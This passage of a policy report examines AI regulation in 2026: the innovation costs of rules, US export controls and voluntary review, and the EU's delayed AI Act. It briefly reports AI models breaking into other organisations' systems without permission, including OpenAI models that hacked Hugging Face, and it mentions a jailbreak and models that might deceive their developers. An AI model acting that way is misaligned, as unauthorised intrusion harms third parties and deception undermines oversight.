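Part of her argument is about timing. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the EU did not regulate the digital economy heavily until after 2010. Before then, its main law on online platforms resembled the American one, yet Europe produced no company comparable to Google. The EU has since aimed most of its digital rules at the American giants, and few people would say that these companies have stopped innovating.

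Bradford offers four other explanations:

- **A fragmented market.** A start-up in Denmark soon runs out of Danes, and then faces new languages, consumer habits and national laws in every country it enters. In 2015, cross-border sales made up only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU.
- **Shallow capital markets.** European start-ups can often raise their first money at home, but struggle to find the much larger sums they need later. American pension funds and universities put a lot of money into venture capital, while European rules largely keep pension funds out of it.
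- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** In several European countries, a founder whose company fails may stay in debt for years, which discourages people from taking the risk.
- **Too little foreign talent.** The EU has no active policy for attracting skilled immigrants to its technology companies.

This is a convincing account of why Europe has no Google, but it is weaker proof that regulation does little harm, because three of the four explanations are partly about regulation. National consumer laws, limits on pension funds and bankruptcy codes are rules that governments chose. The argument implies that digital rules are not the main cause, but it doesn't establish how much they add to a problem that already existed. Bradford accepts that the GDPR has been hard on small companies, and in 2024 she thought it was too early to judge AI rules.

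The timing argument works for the companies founded in 1998 and 2004, but the race for frontier models began when the GDPR was already in force and the AI Act was in preparation. By then, Europe's lack of capital was at least as serious a handicap as its rules, since training a frontier model costs far more than starting a website. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the rules from the effect of the lack of capital.

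In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) give the best reply to Bradford, partly because they agree with much of what she says. They reject general deregulation and argue that good rules can increase innovation. In the 1980s and 1990s, for instance, Europe adopted a single mobile phone standard while several competed in America, and Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders. Strict environmental rules also helped European makers of green technology.

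But those companies were already strong in what the rules rewarded. In digital markets, Europe has often exported its rules without producing companies that can compete globally, and the GDPR did not create the thriving privacy industry that lawmakers had hoped for. Meyers and de Streel also point to research suggesting that the GDPR moved companies away from radical innovation towards small improvements. That is the reverse of the French result, and more worrying for a country that wants to catch up in AI. (Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but so did several national regulators.)

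Their advice is to set demanding goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Rules that are too weak cost money without changing what anyone does, while rules that are too strict drive companies out. SB 53 is more likely to be too weak than too strict, since it lets developers write most of their own promises. The EU's rules for high-risk AI could instead drive out small companies.

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gave critics of regulation prominent support, but it doesn't establish how much safety rules reduce innovation. Europe would probably still lack a company able to match OpenAI even if it repealed the AI Act. California has passed a frontier AI law and remains home to OpenAI and Anthropic.

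### What one safeguard cost in capability

Test scores measure a country's strength in AI more directly than growth or investment do, and one Chinese company has published scores that show how much a safeguard reduced a model's capability. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

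Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. This doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. Much of the loss was intended, because it fell on the skill that Moonshot wanted the safeguard to limit. But people who defend computer networks need the same skill to find weaknesses before attackers do, so the safeguard also makes the model less useful to them.

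Even with the safeguard, the model ranked first among open-weight models on 3 December on an index that combines many tests, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). But such a modest safeguard may achieve little. A model that scores 81% is still good at hacking, and because its weights are public, a skilled user could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

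### What a 30-day delay would cost

Testing before release can delay new models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a rule that held back every new model for 30 days would lower the best score available at any given time by 14 × 30/365, or about 1.2 points. Thirty days is also the longest period of early access that the US government seeks under its voluntary scheme.

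Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November, 5 points above the previous record of 169. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gap equals about 130 days of progress, so a 30-day delay would have taken up less than a quarter of it. Even if progress were twice as fast, the delay would equal about 2.3 points, or just under half of the gap.

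However, a delay that looks trivial on the index can hurt a company that accepts it alone, because a rival may catch up in the meantime. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. If Anthropic alone had waited 30 days, it would have released Fable 5.2 in December, after OpenAI had matched it, and would never have held the record by itself. If both companies had waited equally long, their order would have stayed the same. A company therefore has good reason to prefer a law that also binds its competitors, but the risk of falling behind them is a poor reason for a country to fear such a law.

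The loss to the country is smaller still, because delaying a release need not delay development. While the San Francisco company waits for permission to sell a finished model, its researchers can use that model to help train the next one, so the country's most advanced AI keeps improving. The company loses income, customer feedback and perhaps some customers. If a month's head start is worth $50 million to it, the loss is 0.5% of its annual revenue. That would slow development only if the company was short of money for computing power or staff.

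Suppose the company finishes a new model every three months. If it must wait 30 days before each release but can keep developing, its customers' models are always about 1.2 points behind what they would have been, and the gap doesn't grow. If it must instead stop all development for 30 days before each release, it loses 120 days a year. Assuming it can't make up that time later, it loses about 4.6 of the 14 points it would have gained. This loss accumulates every year, so a rival that didn't stop would soon be well ahead.

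A short wait before release reduces a country's AI capability only a little, while repeated halts to development could reduce it a great deal. Politicians who warn that safety rules will hand the lead to China often treat the two kinds of rule as the same. But a short wait also protects against less than repeated halts do. It does nothing to stop a thief from stealing the weights during the wait, or a model from causing harm while the developer's own staff are using it.

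### The cost of going without

Having no rules, or no common ones, is also costly. Bradford points out that without the EU's GDPR, companies would have faced up to 27 national privacy laws. She cites a 2016 estimate, prepared for the European Parliament, that the lack of a single digital market cost between €31.5 billion and €63 billion a year in cloud computing alone. American companies now make a similar complaint about differing state laws on AI.

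Accidents can also destroy a lead. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company halted its driverless service across the country. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was not the only cause. Cruise was already subject to permits and other rules, so the case does not show how much stricter rules would have saved.

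The effect of lost trust is harder to measure. The European Commission has argued that people who distrust AI will be slow to use it, and that regulation therefore helps the industry. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary, but 66% already used AI regularly. Distrust evidently hasn't kept most people from using AI, although a serious accident might.

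The largest possible costs are those of disasters that have not happened. If a rule costs the San Francisco company $50 million a year and the only danger is an accident causing $1 billion in damage, the rule must cut the yearly chance of that accident by five percentage points to pay for itself. If the danger is instead an engineered pandemic causing $1 trillion in damage, a cut of 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000, is enough. No study has measured how far any AI safety rule lowers either probability, so people who agree on what a rule costs can still disagree about whether it is worth having.

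## Why does the United States resist binding AI law at home, and what does it do instead?

A government can roughly estimate the cost of an AI safety rule but can only guess at its benefit. The Trump administration has given more weight to the cost. On returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He has generally opposed new safety laws since. Yet in 2026, without a safety law, his government held back one frontier model and forced two others off the market.

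### The administration's case

In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), Trump wrote that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If dominance is the goal, a rule that slows American developers counts as a loss even when it makes everyone safer, because success is measured by the gap with China. This is a good argument against halting development while China continues, but a weak one against duties such as publishing test results.

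The plan also calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as MeriTalk reported. Rules for AI can easily be out of date by the time they take effect. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the principles and legislative solutions in a House task force's report as "rendered obsolete", less than two years after its publication. But this is mainly an argument against detailed technical rules. California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem because developers write their own safety frameworks.

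A third complaint is that AI laws differ from state to state. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump warned of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on start-ups. This does burden a small company selling hiring software across the country, since many states are writing their own rules on automated decisions and chatbots. The burden is much lighter for frontier developers, because New York aligned its law with California's. A patchwork is also a reason to pass a single national law rather than go without one. The EU replaced its members' differing privacy laws with a single strict one, but PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* noted that the Action Plan did not call for any federal AI law.

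Officials reply that much of the necessary law already exists. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that he favours regulating AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already reviews medical devices that use AI, so it might well have to approve a hospital diagnostic tool built on the imaginary San Francisco company's model. The sector approach works for particular uses of AI, but no sector agency is responsible for most of the dangers that frontier laws address, such as a general-purpose model helping a customer make a biological weapon or breaking into other companies' computers during testing.

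The administration opposes giving developers legal duties to deal with those dangers, but it has never denied that they exist. In its Action Plan, it told officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption, the use of national law to override state laws, would remove the state rules without necessarily replacing them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Advocates for states' rights, AI safety and children's online safety objected that the moratorium would leave consumers exposed, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Trump signed the bill without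 it three days later.

The Action Plan then pursued a similar goal through funding, proposing to withhold federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) traced the idea to the failed moratorium. Construction Dive reported that states could still pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Neither "burdensome" nor "unduly restrictive" has a precise meaning, so a state could not know in advance whether it would lose funding over a law.

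California passed SB 53 anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating preemption language again by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but did not have the votes.

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and agencies to look for ways to withhold funds. The order also asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. Little more than a week later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, making New York the second large state to regulate frontier models despite the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. That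 threat may have discouraged smaller states.

The White House followed in 2026 with a proposal to Congress that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and in return the largest developers would have to be audited twice a year.

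House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bargain is reasonable in principle, since companies want a single set of rules and safety advocates want binding ones. But supporters of state AI laws would be giving up rules already in force for federal audits that a later Congress or a reluctant agency could weaken.

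Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. That seems to contradict the White House's request for a law, unless he wants one that removes state rules without adding federal duties. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a preemption law nor a frontier safety law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains in November's elections to leave the patchwork of state rules in place for now, but thinks they could eventually bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

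### Industry money and public opinion

AI companies have spent heavily to influence these decisions. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though it also lobbies on many other subjects.

Campaign money soon far exceeded OpenAI's lobbying budget. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. But the industry is divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates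 who favour AI safeguards.

It is hard to tell how much this money has achieved. The Senate rejected the moratorium before Leading the Future existed, and Congress has not overridden state AI laws since. Preventing a federal safety law is easier, because a divided Congress would probably have failed to pass one without the spending.

Broad public support for AI safety rules has not produced a federal law, probably because few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, while the companies affected care a great deal about it. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

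### Early access under the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, which pushed the White House to act. Trump at first delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmed-down version on 2 June.

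Under the order, officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days to look for threats to cybersecurity and national security. After that, the developer can supply the model to other "trusted partners". The 30 days do not necessarily end in a public release, as Just Security pointed out, and the partners could have the model to themselves indefinitely.

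The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had argued for this exclusion, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). He thought mandatory licensing would lead to regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is serious because OpenAI can easily afford lawyers and test staff that a new rival can't.

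Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised the order for treating AI as a national security issue without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. But in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, he warned that secret benchmarks could turn voluntary review into a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents, so Sacks's objection to licensing may also apply to the alternative he preferred.

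Critics on the other side thought the order was too weak. Just Security argued that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used other means to bind one such developer.

### How export controls took two models off the market

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which legally restrict the supply of goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. The government had restricted AI chip exports for years, but had never before used export controls to limit access to a model, according to Lawfare.

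A rule restricting foreigners' access to technology could also shut out Americans because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if the person is in the United States. A company that serves millions of people online can't easily check their nationality, so the safest way to comply is to cut everyone off.

The legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and get answers back, without receiving the model's weights. The Commerce Department had previously held that having potential access to controlled technology is not the same as receiving it, and a Harvard Law Review essay called the export rules a "strained fit". The clearest authority for what Trump's officials now wanted to do would have been a Biden administration rule that put model weights on the control list, but his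 Commerce Department had rescinded it in 2025 as a burden on innovation.

The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Officials had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. The government may have had good reason to step in, since a company should not be able to keep selling a product with a dangerous flaw, but outsiders can't judge because the administration didn't publish its evidence.

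They also have reason to question the motive for the export controls. In February, Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a first for an American firm, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Just Security found no clear explanation of why the controls singled out Anthropic. This doesn't prove retaliation, but a published test that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

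### A request to OpenAI and a secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios described as "the green light" for a broad launch.

That month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI still waited for permission.

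In early August, officials completed the voluntary framework that the June order required and went through it with the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Exempting open models helps American companies compete with China's open-weight developers. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

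The administration has not published the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't tell whether it needs a review or how much time to set aside for one. The government has a fair reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But it could keep the tests classified and still publish a simple measure of computing power or ability that developers could use to tell whether they are covered, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposed.

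The government is also a large customer. Tillipman (2026) observed in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that officials can use contracts to require the tests that the order leaves voluntary. A company that refused would lose the sale.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of security failures over the summer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. Mascellino noted that the accord's commitment to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways responds to these cases.

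Two of the signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the accord a start. Sacks, who did not sign it, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Trump said that if models caused harm, agencies such as the Justice Department and the FBI would "nab them". That would punish some harms after the fact but would not require anyone to check a model beforehand.

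In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. Its first job was to reconcile a Cabinet that Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described as fiercely divided. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and announced dates for the accord's main goals:

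- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates come from the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the companies set their own minimum standards, and the board committee has only a goal to meet, not a requirement.

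State law may prove harder for the companies to ignore. A class action in a San Francisco court accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law when its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI is liable even if its models acted on their own. If they win, the kind of state law the White House wants to override will have done more than any federal measure to make a developer pay for an AI accident.

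### Is this licensing in practice?

None of the federal measures of 2026 is a licensing law.

| Measure | Legal status | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | Voluntary | No stated penalty |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | No stated penalty |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Damage to its reputation |

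Some critics argue that these measures together amount to licensing anyway. Adam Conner made this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again for Lawfare in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). He treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which OpenAI understood two weeks later. Conner's think tank regularly opposes Trump, but critics with very different politics agree with him. R Street, which favours free markets, called the export controls the same mandatory preclearance that the order had ruled out. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June.

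A rough calculation shows how strong the threat could be. The San Francisco company earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. If half of that came from one model, a 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's would cost about $260 million. If skipping a 30-day review would earn the company an extra $50 million, it would be better off cooperating whenever it put the chance of a forced withdrawal above about one in five. The threshold for the EU's maximum fine of $300 million was one in six. An unwritten American threat can therefore deter a company almost as well as the strictest written penalty now in force. Industry executives also told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky.

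The disclaimer still matters because a company that refuses a review breaks no law. Officials who want to punish it must find some other power, such as export controls, and may have to defend that use in court. The threat applies mainly to the few companies with the most capable closed models, and for them the system works much like licensing. Other developers remain almost entirely free of federal control.

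### What companies and the public gain and lose

Discretion lets the government act quickly. The Commerce Department acted within days of a reported flaw, while Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing a safety law. Officials can also respond to secret intelligence, change their tests as models improve and lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. Companies pay no fixed compliance costs or licence fees, and most small developers face no review.

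But companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen. In June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation. Foreign customers have learned that Washington can switch off an American model overnight. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), one industry source said that they would now have "a harder time committing" to American AI. That hurts a government that wants the world to use American AI instead of Chinese models. The 19 days themselves did little harm by comparison, since the Epoch index usually rises only about 0.7 points in that time.

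The public gets some protection against AI-assisted hacking but has no right to know what the tests found. The review focuses on hacking and national security, so it may miss a model that deceives its developer or gives dangerous medical advice. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but nothing in the published rules would reveal it if it did.

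Conner proposes a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided the government discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court. The government could still act almost as quickly, but the power would be harder to abuse. A law would also make the policy more durable, because any president can withdraw the June order with a signature and the companies can leave the accord at any time.

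## Why have the European Union and other governments softened or delayed AI laws?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has an AI law that no president can revoke alone. But on 27 July 2026, the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI, six days before they were due to apply. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have also dropped, delayed or weakened AI laws. These governments often cite competition, but late standards, vague drafting and ordinary politics are also part of the reason.

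### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems than on most others. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit, education or policing, or because it helps keep a regulated product safe, such as a medical device or a lift. The Act exempts purely military AI.

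A company that sells hiring software has to manage the software's risks throughout its life, check its training data for bias and document how it works. The software must keep automatic logs and let a person overrule it. Before selling the software, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the software meets the requirements. For most sensitive uses, companies can do this check themselves.

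Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. All must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Most must also give technical information to businesses that build on their models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

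### How the pressure built

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness. He argued that Europe was falling behind America in productivity, mainly because of its weak technology industry, and called for up to €800 billion a year in extra investment. He also counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 digital regulators. Regulation was only one of his explanations, but it would cost politicians less to address than the lack of investment. A year later, he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

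The European Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but the Commission proposed a delay less than five months later.

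By then, preparations for the law were behind schedule. European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for technical standards; companies that followed these standards would be presumed to comply with the law. Many governments had not named the authorities that would enforce it, and the Commission later missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Without standards, the hiring-software company would have to work out for itself what the law means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without knowing whether regulators would agree.

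American pressure was growing too. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. Both men were objecting mainly to digital taxes and laws on online platforms, and Lutnick made his demand after the Commission had proposed delaying the AI rules.

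### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, would have applied the rules for high-risk AI systems once standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI changes from a wider package on digital rules to finish before the original deadline of August 2026.

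| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
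| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment also softened some duties permanently. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. More small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified quality management system. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property.

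AI in industrial machinery will come under the EU's machinery law instead of most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028. The official aim is to avoid overlapping rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose country has a large machinery industry. Both explanations may be true, since manufacturers benefit most when governments remove an overlap.

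The nudification ban shows that the EU was still willing to add rules. It covers AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. A general image generator is also illegal if users can predictably make it produce such images and its provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

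Enforcing the ban will be harder. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. That is sensible because Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores even if nobody can find its maker.

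### Did the delay weaken protection?

The EU's official reasons for delaying its high-risk AI rules are mostly practical. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council argue that compliance had become more expensive than expected because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. They say that applying the rules on schedule would have raised costs further without making the rules work properly. They also insist that the changes will not lower the level of protection.

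That last claim is hard to accept. Someone rejected by biased hiring software in early 2027 can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but the AI Act will not yet require the software's maker to check its data for bias. People may also go without this protection for longer than sixteen months. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same design to private employers afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, so it will probably matter less for software that companies update often. The exemption still gives companies a reason to release a product in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

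In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called the wider digital package the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split* reports that European data protection authorities also warned of a regulatory backslide. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late, which critics can cite as an alternative to the delay. Drafting them would also have taken time, however, and would not have supplied the missing national authorities.

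Critics also argue that the delay puts companies that prepared at a disadvantage. Suppose a small firm spent €250,000 on a quality management system in time for August 2026, while its rival spent nothing. The rival can now charge less for another sixteen months. White & Case note that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work required, so the first firm's money isn't wasted. But a company that expects another postponement has little reason to prepare for December 2027, and if many companies think this way, their lack of readiness will become an argument for postponing the rules again.

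### Britain: afraid of losing access

In July 2024, Britain's new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that they later postponed it again to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Including copyright made the bill harder to pass, because it brought in a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries that had little to do with safety.

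The British government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI provisions scattered across other bills, including one that would let companies test new technology in "sandboxes", controlled settings supervised by regulators. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's new government, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary", but added that no country could meet the challenge alone.

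Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that on 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, because Britain might lose access to frontier models. Officials also fear that if a new regulator is created, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, could lose its early access to American models.

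The worry about the institute is reasonable. Its access to models depends on the goodwill of American companies, and the US government showed in June that it could limit who receives a new model. It is less likely that developers would leave the British market over a duty to test. They still sell in California and the EU, which have binding rules, and they already voluntarily let the institute test some of their models. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, though, because its market is smaller.

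The same facts can also support a law, because if voluntary access is fragile, relying on it indefinitely is risky too. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain models among the gaps in British law. It also noted that the government can't order a dangerous system to stop. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

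The government has meanwhile sought some powers through a cybersecurity bill. On 19 October, it proposed an amendment that would help it investigate AI-related incidents and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, Britain may acquire much of the power that Reynolds thinks it can't afford, with less public debate than an AI bill would receive.

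### Canada and Japan: promotion before penalties

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was higher. Critics attacked the original bill for leaving the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and for giving enforcement to the same ministry that promoted the industry.

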